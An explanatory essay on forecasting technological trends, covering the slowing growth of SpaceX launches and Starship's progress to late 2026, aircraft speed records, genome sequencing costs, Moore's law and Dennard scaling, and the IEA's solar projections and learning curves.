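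SpaceX's annual launch growth fell from 97% in 2022 to 57% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. The number of launches added each year still increased through 2024, as it does on the lower half of a logistic curve. The company also missed its target of 175 to 180 launches for 2025. Spider's Web nevertheless described world launches as still accelerating, because the total had grown faster in 2025 than in 2024.

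The following year's figures did not bear this out. In early August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT counted 179 launches since January, ten more than a year earlier, and forecast a record of more than 330 for the year if the trend continued (*За месяц 26 ракет запустили 425 космических аппаратов*, 2026). By the end of November, iXBT's count was 279, four fewer than a year earlier (*Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11*, 2026). Matching the 2025 total would have required about 45 launches in December, after 27 in November.

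Falcon 9 accounts for much of the slowdown. It flew seven times in September, ten in October and seven in November, compared with an average of nearly 14 a month in 2025. *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026) also links the decline to fewer Falcon 9 flights. A SpaceX vice president said in 2025 that Falcon launches would probably peak that year or the next, as the company moved its satellites to Starship. A single Starship could carry 60 of the newest Starlink satellites, so launches could keep falling even as SpaceX puts more into orbit.

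### Starship, Artemis and Mars in late 2026

SpaceX designed Starship to carry 100 tonnes to orbit and to be fully reusable. Jones noted that in 2016 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected full reuse to cut launch costs to $10 per pound by 2025. Starship didn't reach orbit until its 14th test flight in September 2026, when it also released Starlink satellites, according to *Россия заняла третье место по числу космических запусков в сентябре* (2026). In November the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time. SpaceX had not yet shown that it could refly these stages quickly and cheaply.

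*The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets* (2026) reports that SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship in 2025. The company's prospectus lists delays to the rocket first among its business risks, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). The prospectus implies a target of about $185 per kilogram for future launches.

NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return people to the Moon, sent four astronauts around it in April 2026. In 2019 the US government had set 2024 as the date for a landing. In February 2026 NASA moved the landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV, planned for 2028. Artemis III is now a test in Earth orbit, planned for 2027. NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, to build landers. SpaceX's lander is a Starship that must refuel in orbit from other Starships, which will require several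 launches close together. Starship flew twice in the three months to the end of November.

Musk said in 2024 that the first uncrewed Starships would leave for Mars in 2026. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX was concentrating on the Moon first and would begin work on a Mars settlement in five to seven years. No Starship had left for Mars by the end of November 2026.

### Has exploration itself sped up?

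Different measures of progress in space give different answers:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Launches per year | Nearly tripled from 2020 to 2025, then stopped growing in 2026 |
| Mass launched per year | Record of 3,194 tonnes in 2025; 2,121 tonnes by late September 2026 |
| Price per kilogram | Fell sharply with Falcon 9 in 2010; its list price has changed little since, after inflation |
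| Greatest distance of a crew from Earth | Rose by less than 2% between 1970 and 2026 |
| Working life of spacecraft sent beyond Earth | Still rising in the 2010s, but much more slowly than in the 1960s |

The mass figures in Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* suggest that 2026 was running somewhat behind 2025. For earlier decades, the figures include the Shuttle's orbiter, so every Shuttle flight counts as a large payload even though most of the mass came back to Earth. The Artemis crew travelled about 407,000 km from Earth, breaking the distance record of about 400,000 km set by Apollo 13's crew in 1970.

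Very few of the spacecraft launched recently were for exploration. Of the 4,544 launched in 2025, 83% were communications satellites and 1% were scientific, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. Cheaper launches help scientific missions only modestly, because the spacecraft usually costs much more than the rocket. Europa Clipper, a NASA probe that left for Jupiter in 2024, cost about $5 billion, and the launch accounted for less than 4% of that.

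Jones expected larger indirect savings. Engineers spend heavily on making spacecraft light because every kilogram is expensive to launch, and cheap launches would let them use heavier, simpler parts. That benefit would take years to appear, since agencies plan missions long in advance. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, left Earth in 2018 and entered orbit around Mercury in November 2026. The record so far therefore can't rule out a later acceleration.

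In *Moore's Law, Wright's Law and the countdown to exponential space*, published in The Space Review in 2019, Daniel Berleant, Michael Howell and colleagues looked for a measure of exploration that would show a steady trend. They chose the working life of spacecraft sent to other worlds, and found that it doubled about every seven years when plotted against the date each spacecraft stopped working. Plotting it against launch date would understate recent progress, because the best recent spacecraft are still operating and their final lifespans are unknown.

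This choice introduces another bias. The first successful missions left in 1959, so a spacecraft that stopped working in 1965 could have lasted six years at most, while one that stopped in 2015 could have lasted 56. Some increase in lifespan was therefore inevitable, whatever happened to the technology.

The trend also slowed. Regression lines in Howell (2020), *How Predictable is Space Exploration?*, imply a doubling time during the space race of 2.6 years for American spacecraft and 3.7 years for Soviet ones. The Space Review article gives a doubling time of 17 years for NASA's missions after 1990.

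A pure exponential model treats progress as something that happens with time alone. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Spacecraft for Deep Space Exploration*, added NASA's budget because it pays for new technology and also for the missions that use it. Their model is

log₂ L = α + β₁t + β₂ log₂ S

where L is the longest lifespan among spacecraft launched in year t, and S is NASA's average budget over several years, adjusted for inflation. They fitted it to launches from 1959 to 1999, by which time nearly every spacecraft had a known lifespan.

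Excluding the two Voyager probes, which were still working, β₁ was 0.089 and β₂ was 0.94. This means that lifespan would double about every 11 years with a constant budget, and that a 1% larger budget was associated with a lifespan about 0.9% longer. The model fitted the data better than an exponential curve, but adding a variable can never worsen this kind of fit, and the team chose the averaging period that fitted best. The model's estimates were still typically off by a factor of more than four. The association with budget was statistically significant, but a correlation over forty years can't show that larger budgets caused the improvement.

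Taken at face value, the model implies that the growth rate of spacecraft lifespans depends heavily on funding. If NASA's budget grew by 5% a year, lifespans would eventually double every six and a half years, but if it shrank by 5% a year, doubling would take about fifty years. Using the model to forecast lifespans therefore requires a forecast of NASA's budget.

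## Aircraft speed and DNA sequencing costs: two fast trends that slowed

The speed record for jet aircraft more than tripled between 1945 and 1965, rose by another 6% by 1976, and has not changed since. The cost of sequencing a human genome, or reading out its DNA, fell more than 900-fold between 2007 and 2011, but only about 14-fold over the next ten and a half years. Growth in aircraft speed slowed because flying faster became expensive and few customers had enough use for the extra speed to pay for it. Sequencing costs fell more slowly after 2011 because much of the earlier fall came from replacing an old method with a far cheaper one, which laboratories could do only once.

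### The official speed record

The table lists selected absolute speed records certified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale. It covers only aircraft with air-breathing engines, which burn fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere. It leaves out rocket planes because they carry their own oxygen.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
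| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 204 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| August 1955 | North American F-100C | Jet | 1,323 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| May 1958 | Lockheed YF-104A | Jet | 2,260 |
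| July 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | Jet | 2,681 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

The speed record's growth rate varied widely. The record doubled about every three years up to 1913, partly because it started below the speed of a galloping horse. It then doubled every 13 or 14 years until 1939, and rose by only 75% over the next sixteen years. From 1955 to 1965 it doubled about every seven years. A forecaster who extended the 1955–1965 trend would have expected about 9,700 km/h by 1976, nearly three times the actual record.

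New engines explain much of this pattern. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, and as they approach the speed of sound, shock waves form, drag rises and the propeller loses thrust, so the speed record for piston-engined aircraft has risen by only 13% since 1939. Jet engines avoid this problem by compressing air inside the engine, burning fuel in it and expelling the exhaust. Jets passed the speed of sound with thinner, swept-back wings and afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust.

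At top speed, the engines of the YF-12A and SR-71 worked partly like ramjets, which use the aircraft's own motion to compress the air. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of ramjets at about 3,500 km/h, but the Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet aircraft, exceeded 4,600 km/h in the 1950s.

Rocket planes went faster. The Bell X-1 broke the sound barrier in level flight in 1947, and the X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. The X-15 needed a bomber to carry it into the air, and its engine used up its propellant in under two and a half minutes. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 10,900 km/h with an air-breathing engine that ran for around ten seconds after a rocket had accelerated the aircraft. The X-15 and X-43A flights show that 3,530 km/h was not a physical limit, but none of these aircraft could take off from a runway and cruise for an hour.

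### Airliners stopped at 900 km/h

In 1914, the first scheduled airline flight carried one passenger 21 miles across Tampa Bay, Florida, at almost a mile a minute, Tipton recalled fifty years later in *Scheduled Passenger Flight*. By 1958, cruising speeds had risen about ninefold.

| Entered service | Airliner | Approximate cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Boeing 247 | 300 |
| 1946 | Lockheed Constellation | 500 |
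| 1952 | de Havilland Comet | 740 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 900 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 930 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,150 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 900 |

Many people in the industry expected aircraft speeds to keep rising. Romberg, an engineer at the Boeing Airplane Company, forecast that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic, though he listed economics and the sonic boom among the problems to solve. In the early 1970s, the industry magazine Aerospace looked ahead to hydrogen-fuelled airliners flying at three times Concorde's speed and, further in the future, rocket-powered ones. It gave only a weak argument for demand, which was that such aircraft "could be of interest" if trade with Africa and between East and West grew.

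Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France flew it in regular service, with seven aircraft each. They retired it in 2003. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic design in 1971.

### What it costs to fly faster

As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on its wings and drag rises steeply, so airliners cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound. Aircraft remain less efficient above the speed of sound. At cruising speed, a Boeing 747 generates about 17 times as much lift as drag. Concorde generated about seven times as much, and burned roughly four times as much fuel per seat across the Atlantic as a 747.

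Heat is the other main obstacle. Air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft reaches a temperature of about

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising altitude, T is around 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula gives −25 °C at Mach 0.85, 117 °C at Mach 2, 388 °C at Mach 3.2 and about 1,500 °C at Mach 6. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken not far above Concorde's temperature, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium, which is expensive and difficult to machine.

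Engineers knew about this early on. *Physics and Medicine of the Upper Atmosphere*, a volume from the early 1950s, explained that an air-breathing engine at high speed has to add energy to already hot air, which pushed the fuels and materials of the day close to their limits.

Each increase in speed also saves less time than the last. Over the 5,550 km between London and New York, going from 300 to 900 km/h shortens the flight by more than twelve hours. Concorde's speed would save another three and a half hours, and tripling Concorde's speed would save less than two more, before allowing for the time needed to climb, descend and slow down. Faster aircraft also don't shorten the trip to and from the airport.

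Regulation shrank the market further. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, leaving Concorde with ocean routes. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. The American company Boom Supersonic is designing an airliner to fly at Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde.

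Air forces lost interest in record speeds too, as missiles replaced bombers and satellites took over much of the photography. The F-104 of 1958 could reach Mach 2, while the F-35, a current American fighter, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6.

### Flying kept getting safer and cheaper

About one in 350,000 passengers boarding an airliner died in an accident between 1968 and 1977, compared with about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk halved roughly every nine years while airliners got no faster. US airlines' inflation-adjusted revenue per passenger-mile fell by roughly half between the late 1970s and the 2010s, and new airliners eventually burned about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1970.

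Speed was a small part of what improved in aviation, even before it levelled off. *Research and Development Contributions to Aviation Progress*, a US government study, compared the JN-4, a biplane flying in the 1920s, with the Boeing 747B. Cruising speed had risen from 75 to 580 miles per hour, a factor of about eight, while range had increased about thirtyfold and maximum weight about 360-fold. Someone who measured progress in aviation by the speed record alone would have concluded in 1976 that progress had ended. That conclusion would have been wrong for most passengers, who cared about fares and safety.

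### The speed curve of 1953

According to a popular story, the US Air Force predicted the date of the first satellite from a graph of vehicle speeds. The story comes from G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, who reported in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve in 1953 to persuade people that spaceflight was coming. The curve showed a vehicle reaching orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth's gravity, soon afterwards. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

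Stine told the story after Sputnik, when the outcome was already known. He worked closely with William Davis, a former head of the office, so he may have heard about the curve from someone directly involved. But without the 1953 chart, no one can check how exact the forecast was, or whether the office drew other curves that proved wrong.

If Stine's account is accurate, the curve gave a better forecast than most experts did. According to the introduction printed with his article, the director of a planetarium predicted shortly after Sputnik that a crewed rocket would reach space by 1968 and that people would travel to the Moon around 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine's own guess at the time was 1967, but Gagarin reached orbit in 1961.

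The curve combined the top speeds of several kinds of transport, from walking and horses through ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. Stine noticed that the speed of each kind levelled off, but a faster kind always followed. The combined curve was superexponential, and when he extended it, it implied that crewed vehicles would approach infinite speed by 1982. The same method implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun puts out, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

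The fastest crews so far travelled at about 40,000 km/h while returning from the Moon. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objects that Stine drew a single trend line through four or five unrelated histories. He points out that runners keep breaking records, but nobody expects one to run a mile in a tenth of a second.

Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he concluded from the curve alone that a scientific breakthrough must be on its way. In 1953 the trend had known causes, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on long-range missiles, and a rocket that can send a warhead to another continent needs only somewhat more speed to put a small satellite into orbit. No comparable programme supported the forecast for 1982. When *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for predicting aircraft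 speed, the official record had stood for eight years.

### The cost of a genome since 2001

In 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting detailed costs from the sequencing centres it funded. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the resulting figures and explain how the institute produced them. The table divides the series into three periods. The last figure is the reported cost per million bases (the chemical units of DNA) multiplied by the number of millions of bases that a genome requires.

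| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost at end | Average yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | about $540 | 22% | 33 months |

NHGRI compares sequencing costs with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. At that pace, costs would halve every two years, which is a fall of 29% a year. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that before 2007 and slightly more slowly after 2011.

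The figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing. This method copies a piece of DNA many times, stopping the copies at different bases, then sorts them by length to read the bases in order. Each fine tube in the machine reads one piece of 500 to 600 bases at a time. The machines that replaced it read only 75 to 150 bases per piece, but they read millions of pieces at once. They fix the pieces to a surface and copy them together while a camera records each base as it is added.

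Short pieces are harder to put in order, so the newer machines need more overlap. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* assumes that the older machines read each part of a genome six times on average and most of the newer ones thirty times. The estimated cost per genome in October 2007 is therefore 3,000 million bases × 6 × $397 per million, or about $7.1 million. For April 2008 it is 3,000 million × 30 × $15.03 per million, or about $1.4 million. In those six months, the cost per base fell by 96% and the cost per genome by 81%.

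The two figures also describe somewhat different products. From 2008, NHGRI assumes that the laboratory can compare its short pieces of DNA with an existing human genome. The Human Genome Project had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars producing one. The series leaves out the cost of interpreting the results, which does not necessarily fall with the cost of reading DNA.

### Why the fall slowed after 2011

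In the year to October 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 95%. It fell by 79%, 59% and 73% in the three successive years after that, then by 15% in the next. The centres had moved almost all their work to the new machines by 2009, so the later rapid falls came from improving those machines and the way the centres used them. Young technologies often have many such improvements available, and the easiest tend to come first.

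Larger budgets don't explain the fast period. NHGRI's spending on the centres fell from $123 million in 2008 to $110 million in 2011. NHGRI did pay for research into cheaper methods under a separate programme, and the machine manufacturers invested their own money.

The slower decline after 2011 was also uneven. Costs fell by about 16% a year until April 2015, then by 68% in three months as the centres adopted Illumina's HiSeq X Ten sequencing system. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute this drop to running many machines in parallel, with largely the same chemistry. From July 2015 to May 2022, costs fell by an average of 13% a year. The switch to this one system therefore accounts for much of the 22% average annual decline over the whole period.

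Weak competition may have contributed to the slowdown. By 2013 NHGRI had stopped tracking two rival types of machine because Illumina's machines dominated production. Illumina controlled around 80% of the world market in 2022, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). A laboratory's costs depend on what its supplier charges for machines and chemicals, so we can't tell from the series alone whether technical progress slowed or a supplier kept prices up.

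The most recent figures are also the least reliable, because they are based on far less sequencing. The centres sequenced enough DNA for about 17,000 genomes in the three months to February 2020, but only enough for 23 in each of the last two quarters of the series.

### Prices since 2022

NHGRI still offers the 2022 series for download, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve can still describe a field with so many machines and purposes. More recent figures come mainly from manufacturers and laboratories:

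| Date | Machine | Price per genome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New Illumina model | $200 |
| August 2025 | Most up-to-date machines | About $270 |
| February 2026 | Element Biosciences VITARI | $100 |
| 2026 | Ultima Genomics UG200 | $60, chemicals only |

The 2025 figure is calculated from the $3 per billion bases in *Sequencing Costs* (2025) for a genome read thirty times, and excludes the cost of preparing the sample. The Illumina and Element prices are the companies' own claims, with Element's quoted in Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe-to-toe with gene-sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). The $60 figure comes from the University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which runs a UG200.

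None of these prices can extend the NHGRI series, which includes staff, equipment and overheads. A fall from NHGRI's $540 to Element's $100 would be 36% a year since 2022, but most of that apparent acceleration could come from leaving out those expenses. Advertised prices alone, from Illumina's $200 to Element's $100, fell by about 18% a year. Even this comparison assumes equal quality, which the companies dispute. Citing its own published tests, Illumina claimed that an earlier Ultima machine was less accurate, though it has an obvious interest in that result.

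### Two different reasons for slowing down

An aircraft designer in 1965 could have predicted the slowdown by asking who would pay for the next increase in speed. The physics of heat and drag was well known, and the time saved on a route was easy to calculate. Demand was less certain because airlines were still signing options for Concorde, though these were not firm orders. The X-15 and X-43A showed that a successor to the jet engine was technically possible, but it never entered regular use because no airline or air force wanted the speed enough to pay for developing it.

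A forecaster watching sequencing costs in 2008 had a different problem. Demand was strong and costs were collapsing, so the forecaster needed to work out how much of the fall came from the switch to new machines. If the earlier 35% yearly decline had continued, a genome would have cost $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. That factor of 170 came from the new machines and their early improvement. Spread over four years, it looks as if the decline sped up sharply, but the switch can't lower costs any further once every centre has made it.

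If the fast decline had continued after 2011, the cost would have reached $100 by the spring of 2014 and about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. Extending the older trend from 2007 also gives a poor estimate for May 2022, about $14,000, which is more than 25 times the actual cost. Sequencing ended up improving more slowly than it had before the fast period, but it kept nearly all of its earlier gains.

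## Computer chips and solar panels: two trends that lasted for decades

The number of transistors on the largest processors has doubled about every two years since 1971, and the world installed nearly a hundred times as much solar power in 2025 as in 2008. Engineers and forecasters repeatedly expected both trends to end sooner than they did. But neither trend was as steady as it looks. Clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2005, the chip industry needed more research for each doubling, and solar installations were on course to fall in 2026.

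### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

A chip holds many electronic components, mostly tiny switches called transistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He calculated that this was physically possible, because 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers could already achieve.

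Chips went through nine doublings in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about two. By then Moore had co-founded the chip company Intel, and people were calling his rule Moore's law. In a 1975 talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore asked what had caused the growth since 1959 and split it into three factors:

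| Cause | Contribution, 1959–1975 |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold |
| Finer lines | 32-fold |
| Better design of circuits and components | About 100-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains account for a 64,000-fold increase. Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines for several years. But the design gains had come largely from filling wasted space on the chip, and he thought that better design could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling every 21 months, and he predicted a doubling every two years by about 1980. Extending the overall trend would have missed this slowdown, because the growth rate had not yet fallen.

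The revised rule lasted much longer than Moore had claimed it would. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives about 220 billion in 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of that year had 208 billion. But Blackwell is two chips joined together, so each chip was about one doubling behind the trend.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For thirty years, smaller transistors also made computers faster without using more power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

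P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k and V² by k², while the transistor can switch k times faster, so its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k², which leaves the power per unit of area unchanged. This relationship is called Dennard scaling. With k at about 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area and ran 40% faster, yet gave off no more heat.

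Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that works at a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in the turn-on voltage lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. With the operating voltage stuck near one volt, shrinking the transistors again and running the clock 40% faster would double the heat per unit of area. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 and turned to processors with several cores. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide up. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, the program can run at most ten times faster, however many cores it uses.

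| Measure | Before the slowdown | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | Doubled about every two years from 1971 | Close to the same trend in 2024, counting joined chips as one |
| Clock speed | 5 MHz in 1981, 3.8 GHz in 2004 | 6.2 GHz in short bursts in 2024 |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | Doubled every 1.6 years until about 2000 | Doubled about every 2.7 years |
| Cost per transistor | Fell with each generation until about 2012 | Roughly flat on one estimate |

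If clock speeds had kept growing at their 1981–2004 rate, they would have reached about 1,200 GHz by 2024. Energy efficiency, which the researcher Jonathan Koomey measured, kept improving, but more slowly. Shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 used to cut the energy per switch by a factor of 2.8, but the cut is only a factor of 1.4 if the voltage stays the same.

Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented the cost estimate in 2023. Finer lines need more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines, and by his calculation this has cancelled out the saving from fitting more transistors on each piece of silicon. Chip makers keep their costs secret, and Intel has claimed that its cost per transistor continued to fall. Moore's original argument was about cost, so if Shah is right, the economic part of Moore's law ended more than a decade ago.

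### Predictions that Moore's law would end

| Year | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Gordon Moore | A fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years |
| 2012 | Michio Kaku, physicist | Collapse in about ten years |
| 2013 | Robert Colwell, US defence research agency DARPA | An end as early as 2020, at 7 nanometres, or in 2022, at 5 |
| 2016 | The chip industry's technology roadmap | Transistors stop shrinking after 2021 |
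| 2022 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Already dead |

Manufacturers were producing 7-nanometre chips by 2018 and 5-nanometre chips by 2020. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. These names no longer describe the size of any part of the transistor, so they are poor evidence of progress. By TSMC's figures, a typical 2-nanometre chip fits only about 1.5 times as many transistors into the same area as a 5-nanometre chip. If density had doubled every two years, it would fit almost seven times as many.

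If Moore's law is about density, the predictions for the early 2020s were roughly right. Transistor counts grew faster than density because companies made processors larger. But the machines that print chips can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia's largest single chips had nearly reached that size by 2022, so Blackwell needed two of them. Joining more chips can continue the trend in transistor counts for a while, but each added chip uses more silicon and power.

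### How much research each doubling took

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, first circulated in 2017, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated the research effort behind Moore's law. They added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to judge how much of each conglomerate's spending went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. This is not a headcount, because the money also paid for equipment and materials.

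The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The study defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The study also assumes that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, and any slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger.

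Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether research has become harder. After 25 doublings, the next one adds more than 30 million times as much chip density as the first did, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't help a forecaster who expects the doubling to continue, because that still requires the extra research.

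By a rough calculation, if the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, chips would have gone through about ten doublings by 2014 instead of about 21. Research actually grew 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. With constant research, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last. This assumes that the difficulty depends only on how dense chips already are, and that half the research produces half the growth rate. The steady line on the chart therefore depended on research effort that itself doubled every ten years, and no industry's research can outgrow the whole economy forever.

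### Was the growth superexponential?

Over longer periods, information technology has improved faster than exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied data storage, data transmission and calculation, with two measures for each, one of performance and one of performance per dollar or a similar unit. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and they run through technologies as different as punch cards and optical disks. The team kept only the data points that set a new record and fitted the curve

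y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, when performance would be infinite.

The estimate of λ was negative for all six measures, by more than chance could plausibly explain, so Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth. They then tried two other curves, an exponential whose growth rate changes once and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially without performance ever becoming infinite. All three curves fitted the past about equally well, even after the team penalised those with more adjustable constants, but their extrapolations differed greatly.

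The pair of exponentials matters most for forecasting. If it is right, growth sped up once, perhaps when electronics replaced mechanical calculators, and the growth rate has been constant ever since. A century of data can then show superexponential growth even though the growth rate is no longer rising. Like Stine's curve of vehicle speeds, the series also combine several technologies, and the overall trend continues only if another technology takes over in time.

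The data came from a collection published in 2006, so they end before most of the effects of Dennard scaling's breakdown. Supercomputers provide a later check. The speed of the world's fastest machine doubled about once a year from 1993 to 2013, then about once every two years from 2013 to 2024. A forecaster using any of the three superexponential descriptions would have expected the doubling time to shrink or stay the same.

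### Forecasts of solar power that came out too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments, mostly those of wealthy countries, on energy. Its yearly World Energy Outlook includes long-range scenarios for solar power. The table gives solar installations in gigawatts (GW) of capacity, the power that panels produce in full sun. The scenario figures come from pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011), pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

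| Edition | Yearly installations in the scenario | Actual installations that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 21 GW on average, 2009–2035 | About 30 GW |
| 2015 | Below the 2013 level of about 38 GW until at least 2035 | About 50 GW |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | About 100 GW |
| 2025 | 540 to 650 GW on average to 2035, in two scenarios | About 660 GW |

Each edition started from a higher level than the last and then projected that installations would stay flat or fall. The main scenario in the 2018 edition implied somewhat less than 100 GW for 2025, but the world installed about 660 GW, roughly seven times as much. Extending the past growth rate would have been far more accurate, though the result depends on the period chosen. Installations were about 7 GW in 2008 and 30 GW in 2011. Extending the growth rate since 2008 gives about 640 GW for 2025, while using the rate since 2011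 gives about 330 GW.

The IEA replies that it was not forecasting. Its main scenario showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) noted that the IEA was careful to make this clear in the 2018 edition. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes a later edition as saying that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". Governments adopted stronger policies after 2018, so high installations don't by themselves prove the scenario wrong.

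Koomey explains a deeper problem with the scenario in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. If policy had caused the earlier growth, keeping the same policies should have kept installations growing, but in the scenario growth stopped almost at once. Installing 100 GW a year for two decades would also have made panels much cheaper, which should have increased demand. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on solar power's share of the electricity supply.

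The reply also doesn't cover the IEA's separate reports on renewable energy, which do contain forecasts. The IEA's 2022 forecast for growth in renewable capacity was 76% higher than its 2020 forecast, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The IEA attributed the 2022 increase to new policies and worries about energy security. In *Renewable electricity* (2025), however, it cut its forecast for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, and solar accounted for most of the cut.

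### Learning curves

Koomey's argument about cheaper panels relies on a learning curve, a pattern in which cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is

C = C₁x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Koomey gives a historical fall of 20% to 25% per doubling for solar panels. At 20%, b is 0.32, and ten doublings would reduce the cost by 89%.

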